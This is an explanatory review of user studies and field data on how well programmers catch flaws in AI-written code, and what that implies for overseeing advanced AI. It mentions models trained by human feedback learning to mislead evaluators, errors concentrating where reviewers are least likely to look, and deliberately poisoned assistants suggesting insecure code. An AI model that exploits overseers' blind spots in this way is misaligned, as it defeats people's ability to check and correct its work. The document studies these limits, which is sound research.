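# What user studies of coding assistants show about overseeing advanced AI

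## What the studies measure and what they are asked to show

A coding assistant is an AI tool that writes or suggests code while a person stays in charge of the program. Since the early 2020s, researchers have run experiments on people who program with these tools, and several found that people accept flawed code and feel sure it is sound. People who work on AI safety cite these studies as part of their evidence on oversight, which means a person checking an AI system's work with the power to correct or reject it. They worry especially about how well a person can oversee a system that is better at the work than they are.

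In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) asked participants to write a Python function that signs a message with a given key using ECDSA, a standard digital signature scheme. Participant 1008 gave the task to the assistant and got back code that was missing an import statement but otherwise produced correct signatures, and it was insecure. The participant worked out from the error messages which library to import, wrote some tests, and submitted the code once it passed them. The most common security mistake on this task was using a weak source of random numbers, which came with the library the assistant had chosen. Predictable random numbers can let an attacker recover the signing key, and testing whether the signatures are valid will not reveal the problem.

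A year later, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) surveyed the weaknesses of the common practice of training a model on people's ratings of its outputs. It listed as a fundamental limit that people cannot evaluate performance on difficult tasks well, added that this will be "especially true" for superhuman models, and cited the vulnerabilities that Perry's participants missed as part of the support. The paper therefore used programmers' work with a 2022 code model, on tasks that took perhaps a quarter of an hour each, as a small piece of evidence about supervising models that outperform people. This inference may well be sound, depending on what the study measured and exactly which claim it has to support.

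### What a user study can measure

In a coding-assistant user study, researchers recruit people who can program, set them tasks, give some or all of them an AI tool, and grade the results. Perry and colleagues compared people who had the tool with a control group who did not. Other researchers give everyone the tool and vary what it returns. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 participants work with a coding agent, an AI system that plans, edits files, runs code and returns finished work with little step-by-step direction. The agent returned correct code on some tasks, code that visibly failed the supplied checks on others, and code with a silent defect on the rest. A silent defect is a flaw that passes the visible checks and can be found only through inspection, reasoning or a well-aimed test. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen,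 Zhong and colleagues, 2024) asked people only to judge code. Evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether a finished program was correct, and could write and run their own test cases.

A study's design determines which outcomes it can report. Comparing participants with a control group shows the difference in the number or severity of flaws in the final programs. Calculating a detection rate, the share of flawed outputs that the person checking recognizes as flawed, also requires a count of the flawed outputs each person saw. Dissanayake and colleagues planted the defects themselves, so they could approximate a detection rate. Their participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. This is a repair rate, which counts a defect as missed if someone noticed it but didn't fix it, so the true detection rate may have been somewhat higher.

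The false approval rate is the share of wrong outputs that a person judges correct. Wen and colleagues, who call it the false positive rate, asked evaluators how confident they were that a program was right, in steps from 0% to 100%, and counted anything above 50% as approval. An undecided evaluator therefore counted as rejecting the program, which probably makes the rate lower than it would have been if evaluators had been forced to choose.

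Confidence matters as a separate outcome because a person who feels sure has no reason to look again or call in a colleague. Participants in the coding-agent study left 43 silent defects in place, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. But confidence scores from different studies are hard to compare. Wen and colleagues paid bonuses that discouraged the 50% answer, and they warn against treating the ratings as true probabilities. Dissanayake and colleagues separate perceived oversight (how carefully people think they checked) from behavioral oversight (what they can be seen doing) and effective oversight (whether they dealt with the defect). Behavioral oversight can occur without effective oversight, as when someone prompts, scrolls and runs code for ten minutes without checking the requirement that the code violates.

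### What the model writes and what people ship

*Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?* (Sandoval, 2026) points out that the claim "AI writes insecure code" is easily confused with the claim "people who use AI ship insecure code." The second claim also depends on the person, who edits, rejects and rewrites suggestions. Evidence on the first claim can therefore look alarming while evidence on the second looks mild. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) reports a replication study in which 27.25% of code suggestions were insecure, down from 36.54%. It compares this with Sandoval's own experiment, in which student programmers with an assistant introduced at most about 10% more critical security bugs than those without. The replication measured a share of suggestions and the experiment measured a difference between groups, so subtracting one result from the other doesn't show how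 much the programmers caught. The small difference between groups also doesn't mean the code was safe, since both groups wrote plenty of bugs.

To judge oversight, we need to measure what the person contributes, which the quality of the shipped code can hide. Let *f* be the share of a model's outputs that are flawed and *a* the false approval rate, which is the share of those flawed outputs that the overseer approves. If we ignore flaws that the person adds, the share of all outputs that are flawed and get through is *f* × *a*. In an invented example, a model errs in 30% of its outputs and the overseer approves half of the bad ones, so 15% of all outputs are bad and get through. A later model errs in only 5%, but its errors are subtler and the overseer approves 90% of them, so 4.5% get through. Less than a third as many bad outputs get through, even though the overseer now catches only 10%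 of them instead of 50%. For most software that would be a good trade, but where a rare failure could be catastrophic, it matters a great deal that the person now rarely catches the model's errors.

### External validity

External validity is how far a finding holds for people, tasks, tools and settings other than those studied. The textbook *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference* (Shadish, Cook and Campbell, 2002) defines it as whether a causal relationship still holds when the persons, settings, treatments and outcomes vary. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines for experiments on people using AI, adopts that definition and adds tasks, time frames and versions of the AI system.

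*Validity in Music Information Research Experiments* (2023) illustrates the problem with the example of a drug that lowers blood pressure in patients in Germany. The drug might not do so in Mexico, where diet and working conditions differ, and a larger dose might not lower blood pressure further. The argument about oversight involves both kinds of extrapolation. Applying results from students to professional engineers resembles the change of country, while applying results from a 2022 assistant to a system that outperforms its overseer seems more like raising the dose to a level that nobody in the trial received.

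A study's findings may also stop holding as time passes, a problem Munger discusses in *Knowledge Decays* as temporal validity. This is a bigger problem for studies of coding assistants than for research in most fields, because the "treatment" is a commercial product that its maker may update while the study is still running.

External validity depends on both the study setting, where researchers made a finding, and the target setting, where someone wants to apply it. A study of students can be good evidence about other students but poor evidence about a bank's security team. Under the 2026 guidelines, a trial does not support conclusions about future model generations, or about contexts with different oversight intensity, incentives or levels of risk, without further evidence or an explicit analysis of why the result should transfer. Overseeing advanced AI differs from the typical study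 in all these respects, so applying a study's findings to it requires that additional support, though the findings may still carry over. The guidelines are new, and nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research.

### Four kinds of claim

The more someone wants to claim about overseeing advanced AI from these studies, the more additional evidence they need. *Validity*, a set of course notes on trial design, quotes the economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright on two senses in which a result may "hold elsewhere". The same causal connection may appear or, in the stronger sense, the effect may have the same size. A finer division is useful for the oversight question.

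The easiest claim to support is that something can happen, because one well-documented case is enough. Participant 1008's case establishes that a person can test AI-written code, see it pass and hand it in with a security hole. Applying the claim to another setting requires only some reason to think that nothing there rules it out.

A claim about the direction of an effect needs more evidence. Take the claim that people with an AI tool end up with less secure code than they would have written alone. Participant 1008's case cannot show this, because the same person might have done as badly without help. Showing it requires a comparison group, and extending it to a new setting requires a reason to think that nothing there cancels or reverses the effect. The effect may change even between similar tasks. Perry and colleagues found that the assisted group wrote less secure code on four of five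 tasks, but their result on the fifth, in C, was inconclusive. Sandoval, whose experiment used only C, acknowledges that the result could reverse in web programming.

The next kind of claim is that a particular cause produced the result. A controlled comparison can show that access to the tool made a difference without showing how. Participant 1008 may not have known that randomness mattered, may have trusted the assistant to get it right, or may have taken a passed test as proof. Each explanation fits the result, but they have different implications for an overseer at an AI company. An expert would know that randomness mattered, and a warning might reduce trust in the assistant, but an expert who had been warned might still rely on tests if they were the main check available. To choose among such explanations, researchers have to observe how participants get from using the tool to the result,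 as Dissanayake and colleagues did by logging what participants ran, asked and reread. Researchers then have to show that the same steps occur in the setting where they want to apply the finding.

A claim that a rate will be similar in another setting is the hardest kind to support, because everything that raises or lowers the rate must be present there at similar strength. The 39% repair rate in the coding-agent study averages very different results. Participants resolved 8% of the silent defects on one task and 75% on another. They resolved 28% in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had fared. With different tasks, the same people and the same agent would have produced a different overall rate.

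This ordering is based on the evidence required, and its steps don't strictly follow from one another. A cause can be present even when the overall effect is in the opposite direction, because something else outweighs it.

Casper and colleagues assert a general weakness in human judgment and predict that it will matter more as models become superhuman. They give a reason for expecting this trend but do not claim a rate. The programmers' mistakes in the study by Perry and colleagues support the claim of weakness, but the study did not vary the assistant's capability, so the prediction has to rest on argument and other evidence. Wen and colleagues rely less on that study, citing it for the observation that people overlook subtle errors, and then run their own experiment.

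### The target setting

Part of the target setting already exists inside AI companies. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) collect the companies' own figures in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and Anthropic said that as of August 2026 its model Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work. "Leads" means that the model completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, reports barely looking at raw code any more. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of output threatens to overwhelm reviewers long before any single output is too difficult for an expert to understand.

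The harder part of overseeing advanced AI is checking work that people cannot judge well however much time they have. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers AI agents that research whether the next generation of AI is safe. At first people set the directions and weigh the evidence themselves, but later they act more like a funding body reviewing the results of a grant. Some of what they must assess has a clear criterion of success, such as whether a proof is valid, but much of it does not, such as how far the results of an honesty test on one model apply to its successor. An error in these assessments could lead to the release of a dangerous system.

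In the target setting, people are responsible for the work of AI systems that are better at it than they are. They receive more of this work than they can read, and must decide whether to accept, correct or reject it. User studies provide some evidence of how much oversight a person achieves on one piece of work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) compares the oversight achieved with the oversight needed and calls the difference the oversight gap. No study of programmers measures the oversight needed. Catching 39% of defects might be tolerable in a shopping website with good backups but would be alarming in a safety assessment.

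Five differences between the study settings and the oversight of advanced AI affect whether the findings transfer. Stronger incentives and deeper expertise could make real overseers better than the study participants, while more capable models could make the job harder.

- On verifiability, how cheaply and reliably someone can find out whether a piece of work is right, study tasks have answers that the researchers can establish, while much of what overseers of advanced AI must judge has none that experts agree on.
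- The overseer's incentives differ because a participant earns a gift card or a small bonus and never has to live with the bug, whereas an overseer answers for the outcome and may also face a deadline.
- The overseer's expertise differs because many participants are students, while AI companies can assign specialists to the work.
- The model's capability differs because participants mostly checked short programs that a competent programmer could have written, while the target involves a capability gap, a difference in relevant ability between the system and the person overseeing it.
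- The flaws may have another origin, because most of the studies used ordinary model mistakes or defects that researchers had planted, whereas Bowkis and colleagues expect training for human approval to concentrate the remaining errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

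## What controlled studies of coding assistants found

Researchers first asked whether programmers with an assistant write less secure code than those without one. Two groups tested this in 2022 with Codex, a family of code-writing models OpenAI then offered, and reached conclusions that look contradictory. The experiments are dated because current models write far better code, but researchers still compare newer results with them.

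### Programmers with and without an assistant

Perry and colleagues analyzed the work of 47 people, two-thirds of them undergraduates and 15% professionals. Thirty-three could use a Codex model, and a control group of 14 worked without it. Everyone could search the web, had up to two hours and received a $30 gift card. The researchers set six tasks, discarded one as too vague, and graded the answers to the other five for correctness and security.

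| Task | Secure, with assistant | Secure, without | Flawed, with assistant | Flawed, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a string (Python) | 21% | 43% | 67% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% | 61% | 64% |
| Open files only inside one directory (Python) | 12% | 29% | 85% | 57% |
| Add a row to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% | 36% | 21% |
| Turn a number into text (C) | 21% | 14% | 64% | 71% |

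"Flawed" here includes answers that the researchers graded as partly secure. The remaining answers were blank, did not run or were impossible to grade.

The clearest harm was in encryption, where 17 of the 33 assisted participants wrote something plainly insecure, compared with 2 of the 14 in the control group. The assisted group also more often used a trivial cipher, such as one that swaps each letter for another. In the directory task, assisted participants more often overlooked symbolic links, which are files that point to another location and can lead out of the permitted directory. The signing task is weaker evidence of harm, because similar shares of both groups wrote flawed code. A smaller share of the assisted group wrote secure answers, but a larger share of their answers did not run or could not be graded (36% against 14%).

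The flaw in the database task was SQL injection, which lets someone run database commands by typing them into an input field. The paper's text reports this flaw for 36% of assisted participants and 7% of the control group, but its results table gives 21% for the control group. With 21%, the difference would not be statistically significant.

In a control group of 14, each person accounts for about seven percentage points. Perry and colleagues also ran a regression that controlled for programming experience and security training. After they corrected for multiple tests, the assistant had no significant effect on any single task, and its effect across all tasks fell just short of significance (p = 0.056). The direction of the harm is fairly consistent, but its size is very uncertain.

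Among participants who used the assistant, 87% of secure answers differed substantially from anything it had produced. The participants who wrote them often gave the model a function header or a helper function to build on, and reused its last output as the next prompt less often than other participants did. Many also changed the temperature, a setting that controls how varied the model's output is. On the encryption task, 70% of those who did not change it gave an insecure answer, compared with 20% of those who did. The difference may reflect the people more than the setting, since someone comfortable with the tool may write safer code anyway.

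In *Lost at C* (2022), Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues found no such harm. They had 58 students write a shopping-list program in C, 29 with a less powerful Codex model and 29 without. The students worked at home for up to two weeks and received $50. C programmers manage memory themselves and can easily write past the end of a buffer or use memory the program has already released. Three of the researchers spent 66 person-hours reading the submissions together, without knowing which group each came from.

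The best-known result of *Lost at C* is that students using an assistant produced severe bugs at a rate at most 10% above the control group's. The 10% is the margin of a non-inferiority test, not a measured increase. Medical researchers use such tests to check that a treatment's side effects stay within a tolerable limit. Here the test tries to reject the hypothesis that the assisted group's rate of severe bugs per line is more than 1.1 times the control group's. If it succeeds, any increase is probably smaller than a tenth of the control group's rate. In this sample, the assisted group's average rate was lower than the control group's, by up to 22%. The test succeeded for functions that compiled (p = 0.04) and narrowly failed for functions that also passed the supplied tests (p = 0.06). The researchers took the 10% margin from medicine and acknowledge that software security has no agreed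 value.

They also traced 564 vulnerabilities in the assisted students' code to their origin. The students had typed 63% of them, and 36% came from suggestions they accepted, with or without edits. Since the students had typed 60% of the code, the model's lines were about as buggy as their own.

### Why both results can be right

The programming language and the task explain part of the difference. Perry and colleagues set one task in C, and its result was also inconclusive, partly because the assistant kept returning JavaScript or Go and nobody copied its output directly. The harm appeared in Python and JavaScript tasks where a single choice, such as which library to import, could determine whether the code was secure, and the assistant often made that choice.

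Looking back in 2026, Sandoval notes that programmers write many bugs in C with or without help, and that a high shared error rate can also hide a difference between groups. An assistant does little extra harm by suggesting a mistake that the programmer would have made anyway. In the shopping-list programs, the average function that compiled contained about two severe bugs in both groups, and both often forgot to check for null pointers (addresses that point to nothing).

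The two teams also measured different things. Assisted students in the C study completed more functions and wrote more code, so the comparison depends on whether bugs are counted in total, per function or per line. Their compiling functions contained 451 severe bugs, 56% more than the control group's 290. They had 6% more severe bugs per function, but fewer per line. Perry and colleagues measured the share of people whose answer to a task was secure, which does not rise with extra output. The total is probably what matters to someone who wants to attack the finished program.

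### Newer assistants

Later experiments with better models and more professional participants mostly find no clear effect on security. Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, recruited 44 freelance developers. Each completed one Java task with GitHub Copilot, running OpenAI's GPT-4o, and another without an AI tool. One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server, and the other was to obtain a user's permission to read their Gmail account. Copilot helped participants write working code but did not significantly improve the code's security. The researchers had told participants that they would evaluate the code's security, but only two participants mentioned security in their prompts, and many did not recognize that their finished code was insecure. The two tasks cover only a small part of what developers do with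 security libraries.

*The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with 159 developers, most of them freelancers. A third used the free version of Google's Gemini, a third used the paid version, and a third worked without AI. All of them built a small website in Python with user accounts and lists of links. The researchers gave each working submission one point for each of five common weaknesses it avoided. The average scores were 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with the free version and 2.26 with the paid version, but the differences were not statistically significant.

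These averages combine very different results. Without AI, 40% of submissions stored passwords insecurely, compared with 17% and 20% with the two versions of Gemini. But at least 93% of submissions in every group were vulnerable to cross-site request forgery, in which another website makes a user's browser send a request the user never intended. As in the C study, the groups barely differed on a mistake that nearly everybody made. The developers worked remotely, so Jost and colleagues could not see how they prompted Gemini or confirm that the control group avoided AI. Jost and colleagues also describe a smaller experiment by Asare and colleagues, with 25 participants, in which Copilot made code more secure on the harder of two problems and had no effect on the easier one.

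An average effect near zero can hide good and bad effects that cancel out. It can also occur when every group does poorly. In the Gemini experiment, even the best group avoided fewer than half of the five weaknesses.

### Accepting flawed output

None of these comparisons shows how often people reject bad suggestions, because participants saw different suggestions and some were sound. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023), another early experiment, came closer. The researchers recruited 30 professional developers from three companies, with an average of ten years' experience, and split them into three groups of ten. One group had an assistant that wrote code from a description, another had one that completed the line the developer was typing, and the third had no assistant. The researchers had set up both assistants to suggest insecure code on these tasks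 and did not tell the participants.

Of the ten developers who could ask for whole pieces of code, nine accepted an encryption key written directly into the program, nine accepted a database query open to SQL injection, eight accepted a weak encryption mode, and seven accepted an unsafe way of running a system command. In the line-completion group, only three or four of the ten accepted each flaw. Developers in that group usually started from code they had found on the web, and they often already knew what they wanted to write by the time the tool offered a suggestion.

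The group without an assistant shows how much of this the tool caused. In that group, four of the nine developers who finished the encryption task wrote an insecure key, compared with all ten in the code-generation group, so the insecure suggestions probably did real harm on that task. On the database task, nine of the ten unaided developers wrote code vulnerable to injection attacks. Some of the unaided developers' better results were due to luck. Four of them took their encryption code from the same web page, which happened to show a secure example, and those who avoided the unsafe system command did so because the safe setting was the default. The tasks were unrelated to the developers' real work, which may have made them less careful. The brief did ask them to store users' social security numbers securely, but the researchers did not tell them what the study was about.

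In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested programmers' judgment without asking them to write any code. An assertion is a line of code that states what should be true at some point in a program and raises an error if it isn't. Some researchers hope that people could review a few assertions about AI-written code instead of reading all of it. This works only if people can tell a right assertion from a wrong one.

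The experiment had 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers. Each looked at ten short functions, assumed the functions were correct, and judged whether an assertion about each one described its behavior correctly. Half of the assertions were wrong. Participants approved 74% of the right assertions and 51% of the wrong ones, so approval raised the chance that an assertion was right only from 50% to about 59%.

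The function with the widest gap returned the elements that two lists share, sorted and without repeats. The wrong assertion compared the function's answer with a list that contained repeats. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1], but the assertion expects [1, 1] and raises an error. Only 10% of the participants who saw this assertion recognized that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct version approved it. Someone who tried an example with a repeated number would have noticed the problem.

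Accurate comments describing the assertion did not significantly improve participants' judgments. Comments that left out one of the assertion's conditions led to lower accuracy than accurate comments did, and to higher confidence than no comment. Kaufman and colleagues designed the experiment to test comments and noticed the gap between right and wrong assertions only during the analysis, so the gap needs a replication designed to test it. The study was limited to assertions from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that each concerned a single function, but neither limit suggests that the judging task was unusually hard.

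### Where checking breaks down

The coding-agent experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues gives the most detailed record of what people do before they approve flawed work. Its 36 participants, aged 19 to 35, each completed six short Python tasks: two with correct code, two with a visible failure and two with a silent defect. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality. Everyone worked with the agent, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have made fewer mistakes alone.

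In one task, participants asked the agent to add up the charges on a gym member's account. Approved charges count toward the total, refunds reduce it, and cancelled charges have no effect. The agent's code ignored refunds, as if they were cancellations. Suppose a member has an approved charge of $40 and a cancelled charge of $25. The code correctly returns $40, so this sensible test of a real requirement does not reveal the error. If the member instead has an approved charge of $40 and a refund of $40, the total should be zero, but the code still returns $40. Running the supplied example again, or asking the agent to check its work, would not necessarily expose the error. The participant has to think of refunds, run a case that includes one, notice that the answer is wrong, and repair the code.

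The researchers followed all 71 silent defects through these steps.

| Step reached | Defects | Misses before the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Participant received code with a silent defect | 71 | 6 relied on the supplied checks alone |
| Participant did some further checking | 65 | 23 did only generic checks |
| Participant checked a risk specific to the task | 40 | 5 checked an unrelated risk |
| Participant had evidence that exposed the defect | 35 | 5 did not see what it meant |
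| Participant recognized the defect | 30 | 4 did not manage to fix it |
| Participant fixed the defect | 26 | |

Two more participants fixed a defect without a targeted check, which brings the total to the 28 repairs counted in the 39% rate. Participants also recognized four defects that they could not repair, and including these gives a detection rate of 45%.

Nearly everyone did some checking, but 29 of the 43 misses happened because the person never examined anything specific to the task. In the second round, participants were no more likely to do extra checking (91%, against 92% in the first), but the share of defects they recognized rose from 31% to 54%. Either they chose more relevant checks or they interpreted the results better, and an employer who only counted how often reviewers ran tests would have missed the improvement.

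The type of defect mattered at least as much. Participants fixed the refund error in 9 of 12 cases. In another task, the agent had to merge overlapping gym classes, but its code also merged back-to-back classes in the same room, such as one ending at 10:00 and another starting at 10:00. Only 1 of 12 participants fixed that error. All the defects were planted in short programs outside any real software project, so it is unclear which rate is closer to typical.

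A visible failure may make people more careful for a while. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task that had failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The 1 of 11 comes from only six people, and the tasks differed in difficulty, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for the task. Over the whole session, people did about as well on silent defects after a visible failure as before one (40% and 39%). Dissanayake and colleagues treat the short-lived effect as suggestive, and it should be tested in a larger experiment before anyone relies on it.

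### Agreement and disagreement

The experiments show most consistently that a person's confidence is a poor guide to whether the work is right. In the agent experiment, participants were highly confident in 79% of their misses, and their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect. In the assertion experiment, average confidence was close to 4 out of 5 whether the assertion was right or wrong, and whether or not the participant judged it correctly.

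The studies agree less on whether the assistant itself makes people more confident. Perry and colleagues found that assisted participants rated their answers as more secure than unassisted participants did on every task. Among people whose encryption code was insecure, the average rating was 3.5 with the assistant and 2.0 without, though the researchers graded only two control participants' encryption code as insecure. Oh and colleagues instead measured how well developers felt they understood their code. Both assisted groups were more confident than the unaided group on the encryption task, but the unaided group was the most confident on the other two tasks.

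People who caught a flaw also took longer. In the assertion experiment, they spent an average of 123 seconds when they recognized a wrong assertion and 97 seconds when they approved it. In the agent experiment, participants took 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of that second gap is the time needed for the repair, but participants who fixed a defect also spent a larger share of the task without typing, which is consistent with reading and thinking. When the same person fixed one defect and missed another, they usually reported checking more thoroughly on the task they got right. People's sense of how thoroughly they had checked, compared with their usual standard, was thus a better indicator of success than their confidence.

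The studies disagree most about whether experience helps. In the agent experiment, beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Participants rated their own skill, however, and there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Jost and colleagues also found that more experienced programmers wrote somewhat more secure code, but they found no significant benefit from security experience. Kaufman and colleagues found no link between accuracy and programming experience, Python skill or practice with assertions.

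Oh and colleagues deliberately included 12 security specialists and found them no better overall than other developers at resisting insecure suggestions. None of the eight specialists with an assistant used a secure encryption key, compared with two of the twelve other developers with an assistant. When interviewed, most of the specialists were already aware of the general dangers, but many did not know the details of safe encryption. They also said they had concentrated on making the code work because they had little time.

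## Whether the laboratory results hold in working software projects

Projects where people already use coding agents resemble the experiments far more than overseeing a system that outperforms its overseer does. Experimental findings that fail in these projects are therefore unlikely to hold for such a system. But the findings are difficult to test in a working project because nobody has a full list of its flaws, whereas experimenters know which programs are flawed because they planted the flaws or graded the code. Field researchers therefore count records such as scanner warnings, comments and approvals, and try to infer from them how well people are checking the code.

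### Flaws in committed code

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest public record of people working with coding agents. Developers opt in by installing a tool from Entire.io that logs their sessions and stores them in the project's public repository. For each commit (a saved set of changes), the tool also records which lines the agent wrote and which the person wrote. By September 2026 the dataset held almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories.

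In 41% of sessions the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, which Baumann and colleagues call vibe coding. The person and the agent both contributed code in 34% of sessions. In the remaining 25% the person wrote all the code and used the agent for other work, such as explaining existing code. Vibe coding grew from under 20% of sessions in February 2026 to over 50% in the most recent months. Here the term describes only who wrote the code, although it often implies that nobody read it. A session in which the developer read every line and changed none would still count as vibe coding.

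To compare security, the researchers ran the static scanner Semgrep on the code before and after each commit. A static scanner searches code, without running it, for patterns that its rules describe as risky, such as a system command built from a user's input. The researchers counted new warnings in the files each commit changed. Vibe-coded commits added 0.47 warnings per 1,000 lines, about 3.8 times the rate for human-only commits (0.12) and 3.2 times the rate for collaborative ones (0.15).

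A scanner's warning may point to a flaw an attacker could exploit or to something harmless in context. Two rules produced 46% of the new warnings, and one of them alone produced 33%. That rule flags automated build scripts that refer to outside code by a version label the code's owner can later move. This is a real weakness, but it has little in common with the insecure encryption and database queries in the experiments. Scanners also miss most logic errors. No general rule would flag the gym program that ignored refunds, because nothing in its code looks dangerous.

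The comparison doesn't show that handing work to an agent caused the extra warnings. People may leave agents alone mainly on prototypes, or on web applications to which more of the scanner's rules apply. Those who write their own code may also be more careful programmers. About 16% of the sessions come from Entire.io's own repository, and everyone in the dataset chose to publish their sessions. The rate across all commits was 0.13, barely above the human-only rate, so human-only commits must have supplied most of the lines. If some of those lines came from data files or other bulk additions, the human-only rate is misleadingly low.

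*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) comes closer to a causal estimate by comparing how projects changed after their first agent-written contribution with how similar projects changed over the same period. This controls for fixed differences between projects and for trends they share. Static analysis warnings rose by about 18%, and cognitive complexity, a score for how hard code is to follow, rose by about 39%. Projects that already used AI tools in their code editors gained little lasting speed from agents, but their code deteriorated too, so a larger volume of code probably doesn't explain the whole increase. Adoption may still have coincided with other changes, such as a push for new features.

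*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) examined projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor. It estimated similar increases, of 30% in warnings and 41% in complexity, according to *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026). The Cursor data contain too little C code to test whether C is an exception, as the experiments suggested. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 26,283 merged changes for 90 days and found that agents differed more from one another than from human programmers on several measures of quality and upkeep.

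### What review records can show

Bodkin and colleagues studied code review in open-source AI projects run by 224 organizations. They counted pull requests, which are proposed changes that others can inspect before someone merges them. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the three quarters from October 2025 to June 2026.

In the later period, someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of merged pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, roughly the overall rate in early 2024. The rate for requests with signs of AI use was a median of 8.1 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors account for it. Many developers leave no trace of AI use, so the requests with no sign of it probably include some AI-written code.

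Review was much rarer for "fleet operators", accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. Their review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Among repositories that were active throughout, it fell to a median of 40%. People who run many agents could easily produce this much work, but Bodkin and colleagues defined the group by volume alone and found only 42 such accounts, so the decline can't be attributed to agents.

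Reviewers wrote fewer comments per line of code in all groups. By June 2026, human comments per 1,000 lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for requests with signs of AI use and to 46% for those without. Over the same period, regular contributors increased the code they submitted by a median of 183%. If reviewers had written the same number of comments on 2.83 times as much code, the rate would have fallen to about 35% of its earlier level. The decline could therefore mean that reviewers pay as much attention in total as before but have far more code to cover.

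None of these figures measures how often reviewers catch errors. A reviewer may read a change closely and leave no comment, or write ten comments about naming and miss a security hole. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that about a quarter of human comments on agent-written pull requests were instructions to agents, not reviews. A rejection doesn't show that someone caught an error either. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) inspected 717 cases by hand and found a clear agent failure in only 35.7% of the rejected requests. Workflow constraints explained another 31.2%, and the rest had no visible reason.

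Researchers also disagree about whether review is getting weaker. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests during about seven months of 2025. They approved 30.1% of requests in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second, and they wrote 22% fewer comments per review in their latest reviews than in their earliest. Approval of human-written requests in the same projects fell over those months. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), which analyzes the same kind of data, found that the size of the code changes did not explain the rise in approvals. Yu and colleagues consider habit the most likely explanation, because reviewers who had learned to trust agents would have kept inspecting the code as closely. But the study did not measure the code's quality, and reviewers have less to comment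 on when the code is better.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found a more encouraging trend. The share of merged agent-written pull requests that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, the usual share for human-written ones. Both trends could be real, since more pull requests may get a review while each reviewer becomes quicker to approve. For 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, however, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had started the agent. Agent-written pull requests get more independent review than human-written ones if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not.

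### How developers oversee agents

Interviews and observation give a better idea of what people do when they check. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents, 12 of them at the researchers' own company. The developers set limits before an agent started, planned the work with it, and reviewed the result. They rarely watched it work, probably because most of them gave it small tasks.

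The developers took shortcuts when they reviewed the agent's work. Several treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, much as Participant 1008 may have done with the signing task. Some assumed that the agent had followed the plan they had approved, and some skimmed its output for anything odd. Others trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language new to them a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding the code looked legitimate.

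The interviews confirm that experienced people rely on weak evidence of correctness in their real work, as participants did in the experiments. They don't show how often this lets a flaw through. Practice also varied, and one developer approved every line individually because colleagues relied on that person to know exactly how the code worked.

Few developers may be able to keep up careful review of agent-written code. In August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Of the 202 who answered, 140 (69%) agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-written code. Still, 52% said they carefully reviewed most or all of it. In addition, 51% found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code. The respondents were volunteers, and the researchers discarded about two-thirds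 of the submissions, mostly because people had finished too quickly to be credible. The percentages are therefore a rough guide to the views of developers in general.

The survey also covers agents' requests for permission to run commands or read files, which the coding experiments left out. Such actions can delete data or expose passwords without leaving a trace in the finished code. Of the developers who said they read most or all of the code carefully, 61% often let an agent take at least one kind of action without looking closely at the request, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference was not statistically significant. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of those who reported none. The association remained after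 the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

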